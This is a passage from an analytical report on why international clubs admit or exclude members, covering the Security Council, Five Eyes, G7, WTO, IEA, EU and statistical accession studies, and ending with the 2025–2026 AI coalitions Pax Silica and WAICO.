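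Permanent seats without a veto would avoid this problem, but India rejects them. In October 2026 it told the General Assembly that such seats would create a lower class of permanent member, according to Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"*. India also objects to a proposal for "fixed regional seats" because it would not add permanent members, according to ETV Bharat's *India Rejects Expansion Of Only Non-Permanent UNSC Seats* (2026).

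India campaigns for permanent seats on the UN Security Council together with Brazil, Germany and Japan. ETV Bharat reported that Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in September 2026 that he supported Brazil and India but opposed Germany and Japan. He also said that reform must not reduce the permanent members' privileges. Russia would have to ratify any change, so it could block a package that included all four.

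Negotiations on Security Council reform have gone through 17 rounds without a result, and in July 2026 the Assembly postponed them to its next session, according to Business Standard's *UNSC reform process cannot be held hostage by divisive interests*. India says most states want more permanent seats. A Russian diplomat told RIA Novosti (2026) that there is no agreed model that a majority would support. Both may be right, since states can agree on adding permanent seats but disagree about who should get them and what powers the new members should have.

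### Secrets and the Five Eyes

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share intelligence, especially intercepted communications, through the Five Eyes partnership. It developed from a secret agreement that Britain and the United States signed in 1946 and has had the same five members since 1956.

Admitting a state to an intelligence-sharing partnership puts at risk everything the members share with it, so the more they share, the harder it is for another state to earn a place. Suppose their shared secrets are worth 100, and a newcomer has a 5 per cent chance of leaking them all and making them worthless. The newcomer must then bring intelligence worth about 5.3 to make up for the risk. If the shared secrets were worth 1,000, it would have to bring about 53.

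The members can reduce the risk by sharing less. If they show an outsider secrets worth only 10, and the chance of a leak is 5 per cent, they lose 0.5 on average. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a wider group of 14 countries, including France and Germany, that exchanged some military intelligence with the five.

But a short membership list does not guarantee secrecy. Snowden worked for an American contractor, so the leak came from inside a founding member. In 2021 members of the US House of Representatives proposed studying whether to add Germany, India, Japan and South Korea to the Five Eyes partnership, but it stayed at five. Its members do not publish their reasons, so it is hard to know how much the fear of leaks explains this. A shared language and decades of working together could also be reasons.

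### Different aims in the G7

The G7 has no founding treaty and holds no formal votes, so a new member would not reduce the others' voting power. It could still make agreement harder, because all the leaders must accept the joint statements they issue.

The G7 and G20 leaders' statements on Ukraine show how membership can affect what a club is able to agree on. The G7 suspended Russia in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, and condemned the full-scale invasion of 2022 outright. The G20 includes Russia, China and India, and its leaders declared in November 2022 that most members strongly condemned the war, but noted that there were other views.

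In 2020 President Donald Trump proposed inviting Australia, India, Russia and South Korea to an expanded summit. Britain and Canada opposed Russia's return, and the G7 admitted none of the four. Differences over aims explain Russia's exclusion better than they explain the exclusion of Australia or South Korea, which are rich democracies and, like the G7 members, imposed sanctions on Russia. The members may value a small meeting, or fear that admitting one friendly state would make it awkward to refuse the next.

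### One member's quarrel

A single member can also keep out a state that all the others are ready to admit. In 1993 Russia applied to join the body that became the WTO, and by 2011 it had settled terms with the large economies. Georgia, a member since 2000, still objected. It had fought a war with Russia in 2008 and wanted international monitoring of trade through Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions that Russia supported.

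The WTO's founding agreement allows a two-thirds majority to admit a state, but members prefer to decide by consensus. Swiss mediators arranged a deal in November 2011 under which a private company would monitor the trade, and Russia joined in August 2012.

Georgia's demand at least concerned customs, which are part of the WTO's business, but Türkiye's veto of Cyprus in the Missile Technology Control Regime was unrelated to that regime's work. Complaints that a club is unfair have little effect on vetoes like these, because the blocking government cares more about its dispute than about the club's reputation. Georgia gave way when it got a settlement of its dispute.

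### Substitutes for a vote

The simplest substitute for membership is an outreach session, in which outsiders attend part of a meeting. Britain invited Australia, India, South Africa and South Korea to the 2021 G7 summit. The host chooses its guests each year, so an invited state has no right to return.

An observer seat is more secure. The Arctic Council, whose members are the eight states with Arctic territory, admitted China, India, Japan and three other states as observers in 2013. Observers can attend meetings and propose projects through members, but they take no part in decisions. Members can block even observer status. Canada long opposed the EU's application because of the EU's ban on seal products.

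Association can provide more regular involvement. China became an associate of the International Energy Agency (IEA) in 2015 and India followed in 2017. According to the IEA's *Association countries*, this gave them access to meetings of certain standing groups and committees. But only full members sit on the governing board, which makes the agency's decisions.

The IEA needed these countries because its members' share of world energy demand had fallen from over 60 per cent at its founding to about 40 per cent, according to The Indian Express' *India seeks to join IEA*. Members and associates together now account for more than 80 per cent, so the agency has extended its reach without changing its members' votes.

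Whether association satisfies an outsider depends on how much the outsider values a vote. Suppose access to meetings is worth 4, a vote is worth 3, and the duties of full membership, such as keeping emergency oil stocks, are a burden of 2. A country with no association would gain 5 by joining. An associate already has access to meetings, so full membership would add only 1. If the IEA's decisions became more important and a vote were worth 5, full membership would add 3.

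India seems to have followed this path. It asked for full membership in October 2023, six years after becoming an associate, mainly because it wanted a role in decisions, according to The Indian Express. In February 2026 the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said India's membership was in the final stages (Hindustan Times, *India's full membership in final stages*). Association therefore delayed India's demand for a vote but did not remove it.

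The IEA admits only OECD countries, which keeps India from becoming a member because it does not want to join the OECD. Every IEA member would have to agree to change this rule. The IEA also gives members extra votes in proportion to their oil consumption, so India would gain a substantial share of the votes if it joined.

### When a club becomes a common pool

Some clubs cannot stop outsiders from benefiting even if they deny them membership. Anghel and Jones (2025), in *From Club to Commons*, argue that the EU has become one of these clubs. They classify goods by whether a group can exclude outsiders and whether one user's consumption leaves less for others.

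| | One user leaves less for others | One user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders are easy to exclude | Private good | Club good |
| Outsiders are hard to exclude | Common-pool resource | Public good |

A river fishery is a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep local people away, and each fish one person takes is lost to everyone else. Without rules, users may exhaust it.

Anghel and Jones identify three conditions that together mark the change from a club to a common pool: outsiders gain access to the good, competition over it increases, and members tighten their rules to control the resulting problems. In 2023, for example, 27.3 million citizens of non-EU countries officially lived in the EU. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Icelandic banks took deposits in the euro area although Iceland's deposit insurance was too small to cover them, which exposed depositors there to a banking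 system outside the EU. From 2012 the EU began building a banking union with much stricter supervision.

A larger pool needs tighter rules because each member bears less of the damage it causes. Suppose each of ten states can gain 3 by lending recklessly, which causes damage of 10 that all ten share equally. If only one state does this, it gains 2 overall, but if all ten do, each loses 7. With twenty states sharing the damage, a single reckless state gains 2.5 overall, so the club needs a larger penalty to deter it.

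Admission can help the EU control outsiders' governments, but Anghel and Jones warn in *The key question for the EU is not whether to enlarge* that enlargement without stricter rules could exhaust the resources the EU manages. They extend this argument to the rule of law, arguing that Hungary's democracy was already showing signs of failure before it joined, but the EU's entry criteria largely missed the causes.

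The theory is better at explaining why the EU tightened its rules than which countries it admitted. Poland, Norway and Türkiye all had access to the single market, but Poland later became a full member, Norway joined the European Economic Area and Türkiye entered a customs union. Anghel and Jones accept that formal enlargement is only one way to manage such access. Their argument also gives little reason for the Five Eyes to enlarge, because outsiders cannot use the partnership's intelligence unless a member shares or leaks it.

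### How the founders' diversity affects later admissions

Anghel and Jones begin with the goods a club produces, while *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations* (Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin, 2017) begins with differences among the club's founders. The paper uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many separate decision-makers follow set rules.

Each state has a position on a scale from 1 to 100, which could represent its ideology or trade policy. One state applies in each round, and its position is usually near the members' average. Members cannot see the applicant's position exactly, and their errors tend to be larger for states further from their own position. A member votes for an applicant if it thinks admission will move the club's middle position towards its own.

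Suppose three members are at 30, 50 and 70, and an applicant is at 66. Admitting it would move the middle from 50 to 58. The member at 70 votes yes and the member at 50 votes no. The member at 30 should also vote no, but if it mistakes the applicant's position for 34, it expects the middle to move to 42 and votes yes. The applicant then gets in by two votes to one, and the member at 30 ends up further from the middle. In the model, clubs enlarge only because of such mistakes.

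Gray and colleagues created 100 starting groups of between 4 and 30 members and simulated each one 300 times, with 150 rounds per run. They tried admission thresholds of 50, 67 and 75 per cent. Groups whose founders formed separate clusters admitted more states at every threshold, and their middle position shifted further. The middle position also shifted further in smaller founding groups. The distance between the two most different founders had no consistent effect on the number of admissions. In a summary proposition, Gray and colleagues state that small, similar groups enlarge more often, which conflicts with their own simulation results.

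The model suggests that a club of similar founders should be careful about admitting its first unusual member, because that member will favour applicants closer to itself. But the model leaves out most reasons for enlarging. Its members do not share costs, suffer spillovers or care about appearing fair, and they never learn from their mistakes.

The paper's main example fits this last assumption poorly. Gray and colleagues argue that the United States and Canada misjudged Mexico before NAFTA began in 1994, and that the peso crisis that year made them less willing to risk another mistake. Chile, the next candidate, never joined. The account is plausible, but it depends on members learning, which the model rules out. The US Congress also refused in 1998 to give President Bill Clinton the authority he needed to negotiate new trade deals quickly, so domestic opposition explains much of this outcome.

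### The African Union's seat in the G20

The African Union, which has 55 member states, attended G20 meetings as an "invited international organization" until the G20 made it a full member in September 2023 (World Economic Forum, *The African Union has been made a permanent member of the G20*, 2023). The African Union had lobbied for full membership for seven years, according to the Wilson Center.

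The African Union's entry into the G20 took little formal power from the other members. The AU gained a voice in agreeing joint statements, but the G20 does not vote and its declarations are not legally binding. The AU's 55 countries also shared one seat, so the meeting grew by only one delegation.

The G20 had no formal votes for a new member to dilute, but this was already true when the lobbying began, so it does not explain why the AU had to wait. *The African Union* (2023) cites earlier objections that Africa's combined economy was no larger than Britain's and that South Africa already gave the continent a token presence. The G7 also has no votes, and it has admitted no new member since Russia.

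Political support for admitting the African Union (AU) to the G20 had grown by 2023. Joe Biden endorsed its membership in 2022, and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed it to the other leaders in June 2023. China, Japan, Germany and France also endorsed it before the summit, according to Project Syndicate's *The African Union Should Prepare Now for G20 Membership*. Two weeks before the summit, BRICS, a rival group of emerging economies, had invited six new members, including Egypt and Ethiopia, so refusing the AU would have made the G20 look closed by comparison.

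Admitting the African Union may not have settled the complaint that the G20 is an exclusive club. RUSI's *The G20 and Beyond* says one seat is unlikely to change critics' views.

### When legitimacy pressure has worked

The Security Council in 1965 and the G20 in 2023 could enlarge without existing members giving up the power they valued most. The Council's permanent members kept their vetoes, and the G20's members kept their ability to refuse a joint statement.

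The outsiders also had some leverage. In 1963 enough states supported new elected seats to pass the amendment, and the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for influence among newly independent countries. In 2023 members of both the G7 and BRICS wanted African support.

The African Union also made one clear request. Giving it a seat meant the G20 did not have to choose between countries such as Nigeria and Egypt. In the Security Council, by contrast, African governments have sought two permanent seats with vetoes since 2005 but have not agreed which countries should fill them.

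There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions matters most, and none is strictly necessary. The EU gave its eastern members votes and vetoes, although it had already promised them membership. India's application to the IEA is a harder test because India would gain votes without having been promised membership. IEA members have reason to want India, whose energy demand is growing quickly, but any one of them can block a change to the rule that keeps it out.

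## What statistical studies find about who joins

Statistical studies compare thousands of cases, so they can sometimes separate causes that occur together in a single case, such as the African Union's entry into the G20. This works only for causes that researchers can measure.

### How the studies work

Most studies use a table with a row for every combination of state, organization and year, such as Mexico, the OECD and 1990. One column records whether the state was a member. Others record possible reasons, such as its trade and alliances with members, how similarly it and the members vote at the UN, and how democratic it is. Researchers often measure democracy with Polity, a scale from −10 for the most autocratic governments to 10 for the most democratic.

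They then fit a model, often a logistic regression, of the chance that a non-member joins in a given year. A logistic regression gives each measure a coefficient. If the coefficient is b, raising the measure by one unit, with the others held fixed, multiplies the odds of joining by e^b. The odds are the chance of joining divided by the chance of not joining.

Suppose a state without an alliance with the club's largest member has a 4 per cent chance of joining this year, and the coefficient for such an alliance is 0.7. The alliance doubles the odds of joining, raising the chance to about 7.7 per cent. If these chances held for ten years, 34 per cent of states without the alliance would join, and 55 per cent of states with it.

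A positive coefficient for alliances shows that allies join more often than otherwise similar states. The alliance may not be the reason, since two governments may become allies and join the same club because of something the study did not measure, such as fear of the same neighbour. The coefficient also does not distinguish between allies applying more often and members being more willing to admit them. Because it is an average over many organizations, it can be a poor guide to any one of them.

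### Security ties in economic organizations

Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, asked whether states favour their security partners even in organizations that deal with matters such as trade, aid and finance. Finding that allies join the same military organizations would prove little, because those organizations deal with security.

One study covered 231 economic organizations and 164 states from 1949 to 2014, using a table of about 571,000 rows. It left out organizations that admit any state that asks. It also left out pairings of regional organizations with states outside the region, because Sweden's absence from the African Union, for example, is no evidence of how alliances affect membership.

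The main measure was the share of an organization's members that had a formal alliance with a given state. When this share rose from its average of 15 per cent to 42 per cent, the state's chance of membership rose from 35 to 41 per cent, after controlling for trade, income, democracy and other factors. An alliance with the member that had the largest economy raised the chance by 12 percentage points. Trade with the members also made membership more likely.

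These figures describe the chance of being a member in a given year, not of joining in that year. A state that joined in 1960 and stayed until 2014 adds 55 rows of membership to the data, although it may have made only one decision. When Davis and Pratt dropped the years after entry, alliances still predicted who joined, but the average chance of joining was only 3.2 per cent a year. Their coefficient implies that, for a state with that chance, the same increase in alliances would raise it to about 4.5 per cent. Over twenty years, 48 per cent of such states would join at the lower rate and 60 per cent at the higher rate.

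The result held for founding members and later entrants, both during and after the Cold War. It also held when Davis and Pratt excluded NATO members, counted only defence pacts, compared changes in alliances with changes in membership, or removed trade bodies, banks and commodity organizations in turn. Results were less consistent for similarity of UN votes. States that voted like the average member were more likely to join, but voting like the leading member had no significant effect.

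Davis and Pratt also examined 68 states that had gained or lost at least ten alliances in one year, as Türkiye did when it joined NATO in 1952. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organizations that included their new allies and less likely to join those that included former allies. This counts against explanations based on fixed traits, such as location. But a state that changes sides often changes its government or economic system too, and either change could lead it to join new organizations.

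### How much weight security carries

Davis and Pratt then compared a model of membership based on alliances with one based on trade. They used a mixture model, which divides the weight for each row of data between the two according to how well each fits. The alliance model received 44 per cent of the weight and the trade model 56 per cent. When they measured ties with the leading economy instead of with the average member, the alliance model received 56 per cent. Its share was about 30 per cent for democracies and 51 per cent for other states.

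The 44 per cent is an average weight, so it does not mean that governments made 44 per cent of their decisions for security reasons. The model included only two explanations, alliances and trade, so it divided every case between them, even if a state joined because the members had promised to admit it.

The size of the effect also depends on which non-members count as possible members. In *The Forces of Attraction* (2019), a draft of the same study, Davis and Pratt included organizations open to all states and counted states outside a region as possible members of that region's organizations.

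| | 2019 draft | 2020 article |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations | 252 | 231 |
| Chance of membership as alliances rise from average to high | 23% to 26% | 35% to 41% |
| Effect of an alliance with the largest economy | 7 points | 12 points |
| Weight on the alliance model | 48% | 44% |
| Effect in regional organizations compared with others | Smaller | Larger |
| After a sudden loss of allies among the members | More likely to leave, no clear effect on joining | Less likely to join, no clear effect on leaving |

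The later sample suits the question better because it covers cases where members had a real choice. The main finding appears in both versions, but the results on regional organizations and on states leaving are much less secure. States left in only 0.12 per cent of the membership years in the 2020 article, so a few departures can change the estimate for leaving.

### Flexible rules and easier terms for friends

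*Discriminatory Clubs* connects these results to vague accession rules that let members favour friends. In her summary for Columbia SIPA, Davis argues that allies get in sooner and with fewer conditions than rivals and unaligned states.

Davis and Pratt point out that members often admit allies without insisting on the reforms that would bring economic gains. The United States urged other members of GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, to admit Japan without making it remove substantial trade barriers. It also supported South Korea's entry into the OECD despite Korean reservations about opening up its financial system. If members favoured allies only because economic cooperation makes those allies richer, and therefore stronger in war, they would have reason to insist on the reforms. This suggests that membership is granted partly in exchange for political support.

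Members can also use admission to bargain with a rival. The United States, which could block Iran's accession to the WTO, used that power as leverage in negotiations over the Iranian nuclear programme.

Davis and Pratt found that alliances have a smaller effect in organizations that require a supermajority, unanimity or a committee's approval to admit a state, which are about a third of those in the 2020 article. This fits the argument less well, because if discretion produces favouritism, alliances should matter most where members have the most power to refuse. The effect may be smaller because an applicant's allies cannot get it admitted if one or two other members object.

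Davis calls geopolitical alignment the main predictor of membership, ahead of economic policy and the quality of government, but trade ties received slightly more weight in the main comparison. The evidence supports the narrower claim that alliances predict membership in economic organizations about as well as trade does.

Davis warns that favouring friends can also lead members to admit too many states for strategic reasons, which makes the organization less effective. Keeping rivals out also has disadvantages. *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, Carnegie's review article on the book, describes a possible tension for leading states between excluding rivals for security reasons and letting them in. The spillovers that FATF faced are one reason to bring an unfriendly state under a club's rules.

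### States that are likely to fight

A club may also want to avoid applicants that could drag its members into a conflict. Donno, Metzger and Russett (2015), in *Screening out Risk*, tested this using data pairing states with organizations from 1951 to 2000. They found that states posing a greater security risk were less likely to be members. Security organizations and those with more developed rules and bodies were particularly selective.

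Their finding means that peace among members may partly reflect which states a club admits. Suppose that peaceful states have a 2 per cent chance of fighting in a given year and other states have a 6 per cent chance. The members of a club that admits only peaceful states will fight a third as often as outsiders, even if membership doesn't change how any state behaves. Donno and colleagues note that the organizations some studies find best at promoting peace are also especially selective.

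Davis and Pratt found no such screening in their main model. States that had fought deadly disputes with an organization's members were, if anything, slightly more likely to belong to it. Donno and colleagues looked at a state's own record of conflict, while Davis and Pratt counted its disputes with the members. Neighbours are more likely both to fight each other and to belong to the same organizations. Davis and Pratt also included the years after entry, so members that fought each other but stayed in would make conflict and membership appear to go together.

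### Democratizing states

Mansfield and Pevehouse (2006), in *Democratization and International Organizations*, used data from 1965 to 2000 and found that states moving towards democracy were more likely to join international organizations. They explain that a new democratic government may find it hard to convince others that its reforms will last. Joining an organization can make its commitment more credible, particularly if most of the other members are democracies, because abandoning the reforms could then damage its relations with them.

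Joining can mean founding a new organization or entering an existing one, and only the second enlarges a club. In *Fit and Feasible*, Paul Poast and Johannes Urpelainen (2013) argued that democratizing states form new organizations instead of joining existing ones because they can then fit the rules to their own needs.

A study that counts founding an organization and joining an existing one together can make democratization look like a cause of enlargement when it is not. Suppose that in one year 100 democratizing states gain six memberships by founding organizations and three by joining existing ones, while 100 other states gain three each way. The democratizing states gain more memberships in total, nine compared with six, but both groups join existing organizations at the same rate.

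Davis and Pratt analysed founding and later entry separately and found that more democratic states were more likely to do both, though the estimate for later entry was less certain. When the two were combined, a state ten points higher on the Polity scale had about 25 per cent better odds of joining. These estimates compare states by how democratic they are, not by whether they have recently become more democratic, so they do not settle the disagreement. If Poast and Urpelainen are right, a wave of democratization will do more to create new clubs than to enlarge existing ones.

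### Accession to the trade regime

Few studies can distinguish a state's wish to join from the members' willingness to admit it. Davis and Wilf (2017), in *Joining the Club*, came closer by studying a single institution, GATT and its successor the WTO. They measured how long a state waited to apply and how long its accession then took. Their duration model, which estimates the time until an event, can use evidence from states that never applied as well as those that applied late.

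Davis and Wilf found that geopolitical alignment affected both stages. Members recruited some countries for foreign policy reasons, and shared political interests attracted applicants that did not yet practise free trade. Communist Poland, for example, joined GATT in 1967.

The two stages still do not completely separate demand from supply. A government might wait to apply until members hint that it would succeed, and it can slow the negotiations itself by refusing reforms. In 1979 Mexico began talks in which GATT's members agreed to let it keep many of its protective policies, but its cabinet rejected membership in March 1980. Mexico joined in 1986, after its relations with the United States had improved and economic reform had become more urgent. That order of events fits both Davis and Wilf's argument and an economic explanation.

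The official date of entry can also mislead. Zambia took part in GATT informally from 1964 but became a full member only in 1982. A study that counts only full membership would treat Zambia as an outsider for those eighteen years.

In their 2019 draft, Davis and Pratt reported that the average weight of alliances was 49 per cent for decisions about GATT and 48 per cent for those about the WTO. They took this as consistent with Davis and Wilf's finding that geopolitics became less important after the Cold War, but a one-point difference is very weak support.

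### Applications that nobody made

Most of the tables record which states became members but not which wanted to. A non-member may have had no interest, applied and failed, or not applied because it expected a refusal. If 30 per cent of a club's allies join but only 15 per cent of other states do, the gap has at least these three possible explanations.

| Reason for the gap | Allies that apply | Allied applicants admitted | Other states that apply | Other applicants admitted |
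|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members favour allies | 50% | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Allies want membership more | 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Other states expect a refusal | 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% |

Records of applications would distinguish the first situation from the second. But they would be misleading in the third, where only the outsiders with the best chances apply. Members would then seem to prefer outsiders to allies, even though most outsiders stayed away because they expected a refusal. Sedelmeier's list of EU and NATO vetoes also omits outsiders who stayed away for this reason.

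The data also leave out clubs that never formed and many of the clubs where security matters most. The Davis and Pratt draft found that alliances had about twice as large an effect in security organizations as in economic ones, but it included only 11 organizations that dealt with security alone. Some of the result is circular, because joining an alliance such as NATO makes a state an ally of its members.

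The 2020 article includes only organizations with a public formal charter, which leaves out informal bodies such as the G7. Its average comes mostly from commodity boards, development banks and regional trade bodies, so it may be a poor guide to a group of missile suppliers.

### Evidence for each mechanism

Earlier studies of particular treaties and institutions fill some of these gaps. The statistical evidence is strongest for what countries lose by being excluded, and there is hardly any for several other mechanisms.

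| Mechanism | Statistical evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Spillovers | Alliances matter least in environmental organizations | Nobody measured the harm that outsiders do |
| Cost of exclusion | Baldwin and Jaimovich on trade agreements | Mostly agreements between two countries |
| Go-it-alone power | No direct test | Requires knowing what states wanted before the club existed |
| Supplier logic | Verdier on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The treaty is not a supplier group |
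| Shifts in power | Pratt on development banks | Concerns votes and new banks, not admission |
| Lock-in | Indirect results on accession rules | Strict accession rules do not always protect other rules |
| Rival institutions | Qian and colleagues on World Bank projects | Concerns borrowing, not admission |
| Legitimacy and entrapment | Sedelmeier's eleven vetoes | Few cases, and silent consent is invisible |
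| Socialization | Similar UN votes go with shared membership | Similar states may simply join together |

The result for environmental organizations fits the spillover argument, because a club that wants to stop pollution needs the polluters to join whether or not they are allies. But Davis and Pratt suggest another reason, which is that these organizations have fewer benefits to give to allies. Donno and colleagues' finding suggests that when the harm is war, members keep dangerous states out instead of bringing them in.

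The evidence on lock-in comes from a control variable in the 2020 article. States were less likely to be founding members of organizations with strict accession rules, but slightly more likely to join them later. This fits the idea that founders who feel sure of their control are more willing to admit others. The effect on later joining is only weakly significant, and the study did not set out to test this idea.

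Socialization is hard to test because friendship can come before membership as well as after it. If allies join the same organizations and then vote alike at the UN, the organizations may have changed nothing. A better test would follow states that were equally friendly before some of them joined.

To test for rhetorical entrapment, researchers could compare applicants that could appeal to a written promise of membership with similar applicants that could not. They would need several clubs that had made different promises, because the EU's promise covers only European states, and its effect could not be separated from other differences between Europe and the rest of the world.

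## The AI clubs of 2025 and 2026

Two international AI groups are too new for the statistical studies to cover. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, in December 2025. China gathered the first signatures for its World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026. Both grew quickly, and both require very little of their members.

### Pax Silica

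Pax Silica covers the inputs AI depends on, from energy and critical minerals to advanced chips. Eight partner governments attended its launch in Washington on 12 December 2025. According to KBS World's *Pax Silica*, six of them signed the founding declaration with the United States: Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) attended without signing. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) omits Britain from the first signatories, so there were either six or seven original members, including the United States. Countries that joined over the next six months included Qatar, the UAE, India, Finland and Sweden.

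Pax Silica's largest expansion came around a summit in Washington in late June 2026, when Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who designed Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would follow that week, bringing the total to 24. Tao (2026) relayed his figures in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, written for China's Global Times. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) also reports ten new countries that week. A total of 24 after ten additions implies about 14 members before the summit.

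The EU joined in the same week. Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, signed the declaration on 23 June, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, a Polish report. The member states had given preliminary consent at the start of the month. But France was one of the sharpest critics and described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe". The Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement and not legally binding, as Tao noted.

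On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces the State Department's announcement, which uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The signatories set out a common understanding of which technologies and infrastructure they need to protect, and VOA reported that they would work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. They also proposed five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains, security and policies that favour innovation. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) adds that officials discussed what the groups could deliver within six months.

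All ten had joined Pax Silica before the June expansion, and neither the EU nor any of its members signed. Pax Silica recruited widely on a loose declaration before a smaller core agreed on something more specific, which roughly reverses the sequence that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom described.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed its founding agreement, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa, according to RIA Novosti's full list. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, 2026, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*).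 One more had signed by 9 November, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman gave the number of founding members as 38 (Xinhua).

Not all 38 signatories have completed the steps that bind them to the agreement. China was the first to ratify it, on 6 November. Vesti reported that Russia's government accepted it later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the treaty's records as its depositary. The Russian business site Klerk says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's resolution, so it may have confused the two.

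The late signatories seem to have joined easily. Several signed through their ambassadors to China two weeks after the ceremony in Shanghai, which left little time to negotiate terms. China says it hopes more countries will join. So far WAICO looks like what Kelley calls a convoy, an organization that admits states first and tries to influence them later. But signing a new treaty as a founder is different from joining a working organization, and members could still make entry harder.

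WAICO's planned work is mostly technical and developmental. According to Interfax, its main functions include aligning technical standards more closely, helping AI systems work together, and supporting open-source software. Members also plan joint research and education. At the conference that followed the signing, President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a Chinese effort to shape global technology governance outside the UN system, although its founding agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter.

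| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | United States | China |
| First signatures | 12 December 2025 | 16 July 2026 |
| Original signatories | 6 or 7 | 29 |
| Latest count | 24, in June 2026 | 38, in November 2026 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty founding an intergovernmental organization |
| Main work | Securing supply chains and protecting technology | Training, technical standards and joint projects |

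The counts are not strictly comparable. Pax Silica's total of 24 understates its reach if the Commission's signature covers the whole EU, and WAICO's 38 includes states that have not ratified yet.

Among the members named in these reports, only Kazakhstan appears in both groups. Helberg announced in June that Kazakhstan would join Pax Silica, and three weeks later the country signed WAICO's agreement. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in creating WAICO and said it could become a leading institution for AI.

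The EU may face the same choice. China has invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to the news site Zerkalo, which cites unnamed sources of the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. The Commission briefed national experts on the proposal. None of WAICO's 37 named signatories is an EU member, though two, Serbia and Georgia, are candidates.

### Which mechanisms fit their growth

Geopolitical selection fits Pax Silica's launch well, because the first signatories were all allies or close partners of the United States. Many also make chips or the materials and equipment to produce them, so supplier logic predicts much the same list. Taiwan helps to separate the two explanations. It makes most of the world's advanced chips, so by supplier logic it should have been the most valuable recruit, but NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* reported that it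 attended only as a guest. Most governments do not recognize Taiwan as a state, which probably mattered more than its chip production.

The Netherlands is a different case. It is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. The organizers plainly wanted the Netherlands to join, since they invited it to the launch. It took another six months to do so, so the delay was in Dutch demand for membership.

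The June entrants may have joined Pax Silica to avoid being shut out. The Carnegie Endowment noted in March 2026 that some observers saw it as a club whose members could use chokepoints in the chip supply chain to restrict outsiders' access. A government that depends on imported chips has reason to join such a club before its members use that power. But the declaration is non-binding, so it gives new members no enforceable right to chips, and nothing published about the June entrants shows that they feared losing access.

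The timing is also weak evidence for Baldwin's domino effect. Ten countries joined Pax Silica within a single week, but that was the week of a summit planned in advance, and governments often wait for such an occasion to sign. The EU's members had already agreed to join before most of the others signed. The founders may simply have invited several of the newcomers for what they had to offer. Chile and Argentina mine lithium, and Panama has its canal.

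The evidence for rivalry is stronger, because Helberg described it himself. He told the Financial Times, as XYZ reported, that groups such as the G7 and G20 were poorly suited to building networks for AI innovation, and that Pax Silica would help shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact. The compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, encourages "digital sovereignty", and Helberg thinks this leads countries to build inefficient copies of the same technology. The United States belongs to the G7, the G20 and the UN, so this resembles contested multilateralism by a dissatisfied member.

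China proposed WAICO five months before the United States launched Pax Silica, so WAICO did not begin as a reply to it. Competition may have affected WAICO's later growth. China gathered the first signatures three weeks after the Washington summit, and invited the Commission after the EU had joined Pax Silica. Both facts concern only timing, and the signing date has an ordinary explanation, because China held the ceremony just before a large AI conference in Shanghai. The invitation is more revealing, because it suggests that China wanted WAICO to look global. A government choosing members for their political loyalty would hardly start with the EU.

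WAICO's supporters present it mainly as an answer to a legitimacy deficit. Xi called it a response to the Global South, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who attended the signing, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". The membership partly supports this claim, since 13 of the 37 named signatories are African, compared with none of the 20 countries named above as members of Pax Silica. But a poor country could sign to get the training places without caring much about fairness, and Russia had commercial reasons. Its deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, said that taking part would help promote Russian products in foreign markets, according to Interfax. It is impossible to tell from speeches how many governments joined for a voice and how many for the benefits.

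### What the members have not agreed to

Neither Pax Silica nor WAICO inspects AI developers or limits what they may build, so a state can join either one without changing its companies' most advanced work. In June nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration under Pax Silica that, according to MLex, commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

The growth of both groups is therefore weak evidence about whether states would join an agency that restrains frontier AI. If a state loses only 0.1 by joining, rather than at least 2.5 as in the cascade example, it would join to avoid a loss of 0.2 from staying out, or to get a free place on a training course. Dozens of governments may sign such an agreement and still refuse one that allows inspectors into their data centres.

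### The UN bodies and the September statement

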